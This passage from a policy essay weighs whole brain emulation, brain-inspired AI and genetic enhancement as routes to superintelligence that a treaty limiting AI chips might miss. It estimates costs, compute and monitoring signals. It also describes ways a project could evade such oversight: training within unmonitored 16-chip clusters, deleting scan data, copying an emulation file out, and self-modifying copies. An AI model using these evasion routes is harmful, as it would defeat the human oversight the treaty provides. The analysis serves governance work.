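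In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and take up to 17 years. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. That would reduce the proofreading cost to $90–260 million and might bring the total to roughly $300–560 million with the same microscopes. Schons thinks expansion microscopy and better labelling could lower this to $100 million and five years, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. Multiplying by a thousand, he estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that.

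Recording has much further to go. The best optical methods capture about a million cells 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Following every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human, or 700 and 860,000 times as many. According to the short summary, data collection has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, recording would reach the whole mouse brain in about 40 years and the human brain in about 85. Zanichelli and colleagues find faster growth, a hundredfold since 2008, which would shorten the wait to about 24 and 50 years.

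Even those dates assume no physical obstacles, and there probably are some. Researchers can spend years mapping the wiring of dead tissue, but they have to record activity in a living brain, which must survive the process and which light doesn't penetrate far. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to record and map small animals completely, learn from them how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and apply those rules to mammals whose wiring is known but whose activity is not. Nobody knows whether rules learned in fish and flies will carry over to mammals, and human-scale emulation depends more on that than on microscopy.

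Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. His optimistic forecast for larger brains is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is lower than his estimate for mapping a human connectome at present costs, so it assumes that mapping becomes much cheaper. He allows for costs ten times higher, and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, so a human emulation could slip to the end of the century. He also doubts that AI will speed up every part of the work, because much of it is slow chemistry on real tissue.

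### The virtual flies

Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known fly model in 2024. They took the connectome of a fly's brain and gave all 140,000 neurons the same simple rule described above, with a single constant for connection strength that they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Stimulating touch neurons on the antennae activated the circuit for grooming. Both results agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. Nobody had trained the model to feed or groom, so the results were a success for the wiring diagram.

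Most of the rest of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, according to Schons, and the model could not fly, court, sing or learn. It also did not include hunger or tiredness, which change how a real fly's neurons respond. A real fly that has just eaten reacts differently to sugar than a hungry one.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that employs Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, cleaning itself and eating. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon announced it had "uploaded" a fly, and The Decoder covered the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It explains that the team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints.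 Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and a few commands back to the body. Two types of neuron steer, another sets the walking speed, and others control grooming and feeding.

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon used only a few output neurons and chose by hand how strongly each affected the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The simulated fly's vision had almost no influence on what it did, and learning and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. Eon Systems says the result does not prove that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had urged it not to claim an upload without very good evidence.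 Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 report, which discloses his shares in Eon.

Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues responded with a deliberately absurd experiment. For their preprint *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of a worm's nervous system to the body of a virtual fly and trained the networks linking the two by trial and error until the fly walked. Because worms have no legs and the trained networks had done the learning, the convincing walk revealed nothing about how either animal's brain works.

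The experiment's reviewers noticed a weakness. Crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm, and the preprint did not test a randomly wired network in its place. Eon also did not train its brain model this way. Still, a lifelike body on a screen is weak evidence of emulation. Shiu's comparisons with individual neurons are much better evidence than Eon's video.

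More virtual flies appeared after the September connectome, including one that played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault found that its creator had trained it heavily on one track, that it made little use of what it saw and that it couldn't play any other. He expects the newly mapped nerve cord to help serious work, because modellers can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles instead of choosing by hand how to link the two.

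Anyone monitoring brain emulation for a body that blocks rivals would need to ignore most of the field's videos. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed criteria for success. A treaty body also needs such criteria to judge when an animal emulation really works, since that is the clearest warning that a human one has become feasible.

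### Could a person run on sixteen chips?

The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored is 16 H100s, which perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. Whether a human emulation would fit on it depends on how much detail the emulation has to reproduce. The 2008 roadmap gives estimates for several levels of detail. A population model treats groups of neurons as single units, a spiking model follows each neuron's signals, and an electrophysiological model also follows the currents inside each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues' newer estimate for a human brain, about 10^19 operations per second, falls between the roadmap's estimates for the spiking and electrophysiological models.

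| Model of a human brain | FLOP per second in real time | Multiple of the 16-chip limit | Time the cluster needs for one day of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10^15 | 0.06 | 91 minutes |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 63 | 63 days |
| 2025 estimate | 10^19 | 630 | 21 months |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 630,000 | 1,700 years |

Only the population model fits under the limit, and it could run at sixteen times human speed without exceeding it. It would not count as an emulation by the 2025 report's definition, which requires a model of every or nearly every neuron, an accurate connectome, and timing fine enough to follow individual spikes. A population model might still be intelligent, but it would then be a brain-inspired AI, which is a different route to superintelligence.

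The table overstates how well H100s would run a brain emulation, because they reach their peak speed on the dense arithmetic of AI, while brain models spend much of their time moving data. Memory is an even tighter limit. A human emulation needs 1 to 3 petabytes, while sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 1.3 terabytes, roughly a thousandth of that. Chips made from spiking units might handle the data movement better, but on ordinary AI chips Schons expects a simple human model to need 20,000 GPUs, far too many to hide under an exemption for 16.

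In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs in 2024. Even on that hardware, the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The team guessed the detailed wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real neuron has.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take 5 to 10 × 10^15 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, though the September 2025 version of their report gives only 10^14 operations per second. On either figure, a mouse emulation would fall near or below the 16-chip limit. The draft would therefore leave mouse research mostly unmonitored while covering any human emulation that ran on AI chips at a useful speed. That seems about right given the risks, though the drafters chose the limit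 for other reasons.

### From a copied person to a superintelligence

A faithful emulation of an ordinary person, running at ordinary speed, would not be a superintelligence. It could become one by running faster, by working as many copies, or by improving its own design. All three require an emulation that can learn, because a mind that formed no new memories could not carry a research project from one day to the next. Current brain models leave out most of the mechanisms by which experience changes the brain, so learning is an unsolved part of the problem.

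**Speed** is the simplest way. On the 2025 estimate, running one person a thousand times faster would take 10^22 operations per second, the peak output of ten million H100s. Extra chips also stop helping once the signals between them take too long. Brain models commonly advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. At a thousandfold speed-up, each step would have to finish in 100 nanoseconds, during which light travels about 20 metres along a glass fibre. A data centre with ten million chips would be far wider than that. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds, so signals between distant chips could take longer than one step, and better hardware would also help. A thousandfold speed-up is therefore conceivable, but the first emulation is much more likely to run slower than a real brain.

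A fast emulation would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people, so the advantage of speed would depend on the field. It could be enormous in mathematics or software, where a researcher needs little except time to think, but it would be smaller in biology.

**Copying** has a great advantage over human training, because a project could train one emulated engineer for years and then duplicate the result, expertise included, as often as it liked. Copying the file would be cheap, but each copy needs its own computer. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a set of 20,000 costs more than $600 million, so a company would do better to hire people. This objection will weaken as hardware gets cheaper, perhaps within the life of a long treaty. Identical copies would also share blind spots, so a thousand of them might all make the same mistake.

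**Self-modification** could raise an emulation's intelligence the most, but it is the hardest route to judge. An emulation could change something in a copy of itself, such as the number of neurons in one region or the speed at which synapses strengthen, then test the copy and keep the change if it helped. If the change failed, the project could go back to a saved version. Experiments on living people could not work this way. But nobody knows which changes would make a brain more intelligent, and most interference makes it work worse. Each trial would also occupy thousands of GPUs, perhaps for months of simulated life, and the trials might be unethical if the failed copies could suffer.

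Whole brain emulation can probably lead to superintelligence, but only through at least one further stage that needs a great deal of hardware. The blocker gets a second chance to intervene at that stage if it still controls the hardware.

### What a blocker would see

The MIRI draft covers a running emulation as a computational system. Fitting the model counts as a training run, because it adjusts a network's parameters by search, but scanning the brain does not. At 10^19 operations per simulated second, a project that fitted a human model by running it would pass the prohibited total of 10^24 operations after 28 hours of simulated activity.

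The strategy in the 2025 report would avoid this. Researchers would do the fitting on small animals and then apply the learned rules to a human scan. Suppose simulating a fly neuron takes as much computation as the higher estimate for a mouse neuron. A fly brain would then take about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, and the simulation would reach even the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations only after about sixteen years of simulated time. Recordings last minutes or hours, so all the fitting could happen below the threshold, and the human model might need no training run at all. A mandate that relied on training limits would miss the project until somebody started the finished emulation.

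An inspector would have plenty of other signs to look for. The Wellcome plan for scanning a mouse brain called for 20 electron microscopes running for five years. A human brain has 2,200 to 3,600 times the volume of a mouse's, so scanning one in the same time would take roughly 43,000 to 71,000 such microscopes. Expansion microscopy and faster instruments should reduce the number, but the operation would still resemble a large factory. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* envisages a coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN, with a budget above $10 billion.

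Storage would also be conspicuous, though less reliably. Estimates for the raw images of a human brain run from 1 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill 33 million to 93 million 30-terabyte hard drives. The best compression methods shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave at least 260,000 drives. But a project confident in its tracing software could process one region at a time and delete the images, keeping only a model of a few petabytes, so inspectors shouldn't rely on finding the drives.

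Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 including neighbouring fields. A blocker could know most of them by name and would notice if a government hired fifty at once. However, a halt to AI research would probably enlarge the field.

On Schons's optimistic dates, a convincing mouse emulation would precede a human one by roughly a decade, far longer than the two or three years that an alert authority might need to act. A serious project should also become visible well before it emulates a mouse brain.

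Whole brain emulation requires both a scan of a brain and the rules for turning that scan into a working model, and either could come first. If laboratories had already mapped several human brains for medical reasons when somebody worked out the rules, the only remaining step would be to load a file and run it. A blocker's warning time might then shrink from a decade to months. A blocker should therefore treat the first complete human scan at the level of synapses as a decisive event, even if nobody can yet use it.

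The early steps have no single chokepoint. Electron microscopes might have been one, but expansion microscopy lets laboratories do much of the work with light microscopes. The best chokepoint is the final step, running the emulation. A human emulation needs thousands of AI chips to run at a useful speed, and the draft already requires those chips to be kept in monitored buildings. This protection lasts only as long as emulations need such chips.

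Monitoring this research therefore looks better than banning it, at least for now. A treaty could leave work on worms, flies, fish and mice unrestricted and only ask laboratories to report any validated emulation of a mammal. It could require a licence to scan a whole human brain at synaptic resolution, to store the resulting map, or to run a human-scale model. This would do little harm to medicine in the next decade, because no one is close to doing any of the three. A ban on all connectomics would sacrifice research on neurological and psychiatric illness to prevent something that an authority monitoring the field can probably stop later.

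### Would emulated people be safer than AI?

Some researchers want to speed up work on emulation because they expect it to be a safer way to create powerful minds. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers three reasons for this view: people would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, an emulation would inherit human motives, and the transition would be slower. If these researchers are right, a mandate that blocked both emulation and AI would rule out the safer route.

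The most attractive argument for emulation concerns motives. Nobody knows how to reliably give an AI decent values, but many people already have them. A project could choose to emulate someone with a long record of honesty and good judgement, and psychologists could interview the emulation and compare it with the original. Even a hostile emulation would want things that humans can recognise. Schons took up the subject partly because he hoped human patterns of thought would make AI easier to align, but he says he is now less sure, given how fast AI is advancing.

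His doubt about timing carries much less weight under a blocking mandate. An emulation in the late 2040s will probably come too late to help if AI continues at its present pace, but it has time to arrive first if a treaty stops AI for several decades, as Scher and colleagues expect theirs might. A halt therefore strengthens the case for allowing emulation research, and also makes it more likely that somebody will complete an emulation.

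The argument from a known character has a more serious problem. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from data on many brains, because no one will be able to collect enough from a single person. A generic emulation could be human in structure, but it would have no record of honesty and no original to compare it with. Small errors in its learning rules might not show up in a short interview but might change its personality over months.

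Human motives are not especially safe either. Plenty of people have behaved well until they acquired power, and no one has ever been able to think a thousand times faster than everybody else or fill an organisation with copies of themselves. Whoever owned the computer could also coerce an emulation, or copy it until one copy agreed to cooperate. Even if emulation is the safer route, research towards it may teach engineers the brain's methods before they can emulate a whole person, and they could use those methods to build another AI.

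Bostrom adds that emulation would not remove the danger from AI. Somebody would eventually want to build an AI anyway, and the world would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulated researchers might make the second transition much safer by solving the alignment problem beforehand. That is the best reason to permit emulations, but it depends on the first transition going well.

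These arguments don't justify exempting emulations as a class. But a licence like the one suggested earlier for uploading projects could allow an emulation to run in a monitored facility, with limits on its speed, the number of copies and any changes to its design. Inspectors could check the speed and number of copies from the amount of hardware in use. Design changes would be harder to verify, and all the limits would fail if someone stole the emulation file. A 100-gigabit line could carry the 1 to 3 petabytes out of the building in one to three days.

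## Brain research that could yield AI before an emulation

An emulation project could lead to a dangerous AI without ever emulating anyone. Researchers who try to copy a brain learn how brains work, and engineers may need only part of that knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI, which uses algorithms from the brain but doesn't copy a particular person. An emulation of a retired teacher would remember her pupils, while a brain-inspired AI would start with no memories. It would learn from its own experience, using something like the learning method of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most perception and thought.

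Bostrom calls this "neuromorphic AI". It is a program that could run on ordinary chips, unlike neuromorphic hardware, which consists of chips built from neuron-like units. Existing AI borrows loosely from the brain, since both are networks of simple units and can learn from rewards. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom suggests that researchers may need to discover only a few more basic principles before somebody can build this kind of AI.

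### Why the AI might come first

Bostrom expects that work on emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude and distorted copy of a human mind. This assumes that partial knowledge of the brain is enough to build an AI, that researchers will gain that knowledge before they can make a faithful emulation, and that somebody will use it.

Partial knowledge of the brain may be enough to build an AI, because much of the brain's detail probably has little to do with intelligence. An emulation has to reproduce a person's quirks and memories, but an AI doesn't need them. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in a small genome. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. With that one design,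 people have learned to farm, do physics and build rockets, although evolution didn't prepare them for any of these.

The dangerous part of what brain research could reveal is probably the brain's learning method. A model that reproduced the brain's fast electrical signals but none of its slower changes might behave like a person for half a minute. It couldn't form lasting memories or new concepts, so it might be no more useful than existing language models.

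It is less certain that researchers will understand learning before they can emulate a whole brain. They will probably solve the problems of emulation one at a time, and they will test their methods on small pieces of tissue first. The strategy in the 2025 emulation report makes an early discovery more likely, because researchers following it would look for general rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour. But learning depends on slow molecular changes that are hard to record, so it may be one of the last things they understand. In that case, the AI might arrive only shortly before the emulation.

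The premise that somebody will use the knowledge looks safest, because investors don't need to believe in superintelligence to pay for this research. Flourish, a start-up that develops AI models inspired by the brain, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). It aims to use much less power than language models do, and says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information.

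Bostrom considers copying the brain's learning method a worse way to reach machine intelligence than working from mathematical first principles. He compares it to copying a classmate's exam answers, which can earn a good mark without much understanding. Engineers who took this route might build something very capable and still be unable to predict what its goals would be.

### Does emulation research do more harm than good?

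Anyone who accepts all three premises has a reason to oppose emulation research altogether. A completed emulation might be a great help, since a well-chosen person running as software could work on making AI safe. But the danger starts with the first useful discovery, before there is any benefit. A project that stops halfway gives AI developers new methods without producing an emulation. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 10 per cent chance of finishing and otherwise stops at such a point. The benefit of success would then have to be nine times the harm of failure for the project to break even.

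Where researchers can't measure how part of the brain works, they may train a neural network to fill the gap. Training a network to be useful is much easier than making it work like a human brain, so each such repair might make the system more capable and less human. That would weaken the main argument for emulating people instead of building AI. Secrecy would not help much, because a project that cost billions of dollars and lasted decades could hardly keep its methods secret.

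One objection is that this spill-over has barely happened. Today's leading AI systems owe very little to connectomics, and most of the help has gone the other way. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes how the company developed neural networks to trace neurons through images of brain tissue, which people used to do by hand. In return, machine-learning teams now widely use TensorStore, which Google's researchers wrote to store their enormous datasets, but it offers no new theory of intelligence. Opponents of emulation can reply that neuroscientists haven't yet learned anything worth taking. They may be right, but then the historical record is weak evidence for either side.

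Another objection is that mapping a brain and explaining how it learns are different kinds of research. A laboratory can record where every synapse is without knowing why any of them grew stronger. Even Byrnes, who fears brain-inspired AI far more than most researchers do, has argued for connectomics.

The case against emulation assumes that a large AI industry will use whatever neuroscientists discover. A blocking mandate would bar the big companies from doing so and give emulation research decades to finish. The remaining danger would come from small groups working in secret, and its size would depend on how much hardware they need.

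### How little hardware might be enough

At one extreme, Byrnes thinks a human-level, brain-like AI could run on one gaming graphics card, and that training it from scratch would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. He bases the comparison on GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the brain-like AI would take about 2 × 10^22.

The MIRI draft would require a developer to get approval for a training run of that size, which is twice the approval threshold but only a fiftieth of the prohibited size. A developer could evade this rule by doing the run in about 15 days on the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored. To make the run take two years, the coalition would have to lower the cluster limit to about a third of one H100, roughly the capacity of a high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer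 computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try.

Byrnes explained his reasoning in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) there to mean a machine as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He starts from Joe Carlsmith's estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that a computer would need 1 to 100 operations to match each one. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Byrnes prefers the lower figures and thinks 10^14 is more than enough.

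He expects a further reduction in computing requirements because engineers would use the brain's method without simulating its neurons. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a processor speed of about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduces the console perfectly has trouble running at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster. Less exact programs could run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, though they generally needed patches for particular games. Whole brain emulation is like the exact program, and brain-inspired AI is like the less exact ones. He also estimates that everything a brain has learned would fit into about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. An emulation needs 1 to 3 petabytes, at least 80,000 times as much.

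Carlsmith's range is wide enough to change the legal position completely. The table assumes that a machine, like a person, needs 20 years of experience, and that it does as much computing as a brain does in 20 years. It can get that experience in less time by running faster or learning from many experiences at once.

| Operations per second in the brain | Total over 20 years | Under the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
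|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | No approval needed | 5 days |
| 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 46 days |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | 15 months |
| 10^16 | 6 × 10^24 | Banned | 13 years |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | Banned | 126 years |

In the top two rows, a small group could train the AI in secret within weeks, but in the bottom two it would need far more chips than it could legally hide. Most forecasters have expected requirements closer to the bottom rows. When Byrnes wrote his post, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that, five years after human-level AI was first demonstrated, running it would take 3 × 10^17 operations per second, equivalent to about 300 H100s. Byrnes suspects that these forecasters were imagining a larger language model rather than a new kind of algorithm.

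### Learning from less data

Arguments for a cheaper training method often start from the fact that people learn from far less data than AI models do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) notes that a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model learns from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A better algorithm might close this gap and make training much cheaper.

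The post argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects in a simple video game. Players then took more than 20 minutes to finish it, up from under two. A child also sees, hears and touches things all day, which may provide as much information as the text used to train a language model. The post concludes that most of the plausible ways to close the gap would take more computation than today's systems use.

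A rough calculation shows why the two sides can disagree so widely. Training an ordinary neural network takes about six operations per parameter per token. A network with 100 trillion parameters, about one for every synapse in a brain, would therefore need 6 × 10^22 operations to learn from 100 million words. If it also had to learn from 10 trillion tokens of sights and sounds, it would need 6 × 10^27 operations, which is 6,000 times the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

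In the comments, Byrnes replies that people who are born blind, or are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, although vision and hearing supply more than 99.5 per cent of the data reaching the brain. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar point about disability. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a huge stream of sights and sounds. But even half a per cent of 10 trillion tokens would still put the brain-sized network past the ban by a factor of 30.

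But the arithmetic assumes that the network uses every parameter at every step. According to Carlsmith's figures, a typical brain synapse carries a signal only once every one to ten seconds. An algorithm that used its parameters as rarely could learn from a lot of data with little computing. Byrnes treats data efficiency as secondary and bases his estimate mainly on how much computing the brain does.

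Making networks larger probably won't match the brain's efficiency in learning from data. A comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2* applies a well-known formula relating a language model's size and data to its performance, and finds that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. The gap between models and people is between a thousandfold and a millionfold. If that is right, matching people requires some new method, but the calculation doesn't show that the method would need little computing power.

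### Would a large version come first?

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a better method may exist but expects its first version to be inefficient, as first versions usually are. The commenter therefore predicts that developers would use a very large cluster to train a system able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also estimates, from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. Multiplying Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 by that factor would give between 14 months and 12 years on 16 H100s.

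Byrnes thinks the step would be much shorter. Once the method does anything impressive, he expects developers to need zero to 30 person-years of work, and at most two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. Neuroscientists have published some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain, and he expects developers to find the remaining tricks in them as soon as they understand the main idea. At that point, tens of thousands of groups around the world might be able to train a superintelligence. He guesses, with little confidence, that the new method itself is "probably 5–25 years" away.

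A clumsy and expensive first version seems more likely, since most technologies begin that way. But a blocking mandate would weaken this source of warning. If large clusters were under inspection, nobody could openly build the expensive version, and outside researchers would have good reason to keep working on small models until they found an efficient one. Without big experiments they might progress more slowly, which would delay the danger, but the first visible sign might then be a version that already ran on a few chips.

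Byrnes also doubts that language models will ever become superintelligent, a view he thinks more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety reject. A blocker doesn't have to decide whether he is right, because language models need many chips and chip limits can control them either way. But it does need to know whether a second method exists that those limits would miss.

### What the MIRI draft says about other kinds of AI

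Scher and colleagues concede that methods that need few chips could defeat their agreement, and their main answer is to restrict research. The draft agreement covers work on machine learning and on "other artificial intelligence paradigms" if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. In their notes, they name four fields that the coalition might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence: connectomics, brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating evolution) and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic.

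The draft sorts restricted research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Governments must monitor Controlled research and share it with the coalition's technical body. They must prevent Banned research, and may not fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general intelligence. The technical body can use its emergency power to change these boundaries, so the coalition could respond quickly to a discovery in neuroscience.

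Finding the research is harder. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. This could work for language models, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But Scher and colleagues admit that work on an alternative kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". The discovery may also come from a neuroscientist who has never worked in AI and whom nobody is tracking.

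They point to precedents for controlling knowledge, including American export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. But Byrnes, apparently thinking of the same episode, says that restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop it from spreading and that the courts then struck them down as unconstitutional. He considers a ban on publishing small experimental models too unlikely to be worth discussing.

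### Where to draw the line

Three hypothetical projects show how hard it is to decide which research to restrict. The first is a university's map of a mouse brain for research on epilepsy. Under the MIRI draft this is medical science, and it should probably stay unrestricted. The map shows where the synapses are but not the rule that changes them, and the project is large enough for inspectors to find easily. The map could still become useful to AI developers once they have a theory of learning to check against it, and nobody can withdraw it after publication. The blocker might therefore ask laboratories to report large recordings of how synapses change while an animal learns.

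The second project is a paper that sets out a theory of how the cortex learns. If the theory is right and would greatly reduce the cost of training a general AI, the draft allows the coalition to ban it. But an official may not be able to tell from the paper whether it meets those conditions. Neuroscientists already have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Banning them all would stop much ordinary brain science, but if the coalition banned only the correct one, everybody would learn which it was. To judge the theories properly, the coalition would need its own team to turn them into working programs, which is the research it is trying to prevent. Restricting publication would also raise a constitutional question in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case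 before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a restriction violates free speech.

The third project is a program that applies the theory. Suppose three programmers find that it learns unfamiliar video games about as quickly as a person does. The law is much clearer here, because the program is an AI, running it involves training, and it improves the methods for building general systems. Inspectors reviewing a declared training run would also notice it, because Scher and colleagues want them to approve only familiar methods. But the programmers could copy the code in seconds and might never need to declare anything.

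If Byrnes's critics are right about hardware, the blocker can leave the theory unrestricted and restrict only the code, because turning it into a superintelligence would still require a large cluster. If Byrnes is right, restricting the code would be too late, because a project that needs two years or less would finish before a treaty body that takes two or three years to find and stop it.

Since nobody knows which is true, the blocker could classify theories of learning as Controlled research and set a test for moving them into the Banned class. A suitable test would measure efficiency instead of intelligence, since early versions may do nothing impressive. For example, a theory might be banned if a program based on it matched ordinary neural networks on varied small tasks with a hundredth of the computation. Researchers could run the test on their own machines and report the result through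 the secure channel that the draft requires governments to set up for accidental discoveries.

Such a system would depend heavily on researchers' willingness to report themselves. There is some precedent in the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to forgo certain experiments with recombinant DNA because they feared the results. But according to Byrnes, many of the people looking for a replacement for language models sincerely believe that their work will make AI safer. They might therefore see no reason to stop.

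## Biological and genetic enhancement of human intelligence

Biological enhancement would make people, rather than machines, more intelligent. People already use its weakest methods, such as better food and stimulant drugs. The strongest would choose or change the genes of embryos. Unlike the other routes, this one has supporters among the people who most want AI halted, because they hope smarter humans could make AI safe.

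Researchers usually state the gains in IQ points. Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 740 scores above 145.

### Food, drugs, training and implants

Bostrom expects only modest gains from nutrition and doubts that drugs will do much, according to *SRG 4*, the reading group's guide to his pages on biology. In the discussion below the guide, one reader estimates that adding iodine to deficient diets raises intelligence by an average of 3 to 4 IQ points. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who studies supplements, told the group he wouldn't be surprised if creatine gave normal people an extra 3. Average test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the rise may be ending. Readers attribute it to better nutrition,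 smaller families and less lead in children's blood.

None of these methods gets anyone near superintelligence. Most of the gains come from removing something harmful or supplying something missing, so they stop once the problem is corrected. A child who already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more. Training mostly improves people at the task they practise.

Bostrom thinks brain-computer interfaces, which usually work through electrodes, are unlikely to produce a superintelligence. Implanting electrodes can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, so healthy people would want a large benefit in return, and he doesn't see where it would come from. The eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, more than it can think about. A device that did the extra thinking would itself be an AI, which wouldn't need to be implanted. He also doubts that people could download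 knowledge from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Today's implants relieve Parkinson's disease, let patients move robot arms and help paralysed people communicate. In 2023 two Californian teams turned patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the pace of ordinary conversation, which greatly helps people who cannot talk but doesn't increase their intelligence.

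### The gain from choosing an embryo

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. To select for intelligence, it would give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts intelligence by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.

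The average gain depends on R², the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains across the population. The predicted IQs of unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × R points. Those of embryos from the same couple vary less, because the embryos draw on the same four sets of chromosomes. Their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is half as large, so their standard deviation is 15 × √(R²/2) points.

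Now suppose the couple has n embryos and picks the one with the highest score. Let E(n) be the average size of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

G = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

For ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. If the score explains 10 per cent of the variation, the standard deviation among the embryos is 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points, and the gain is about 5 points. If it explains 50 per cent, the standard deviation is 7.5 points and the gain is about 11.5.

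| Variation explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 11.9 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

When parents select embryos for intelligence, each extra embryo adds less to the gain. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only 63 per cent, and a typical IVF cycle yields about five that a clinic can test. A better polygenic score helps more, although it has to explain four times as much of the variation in intelligence to double the gain.

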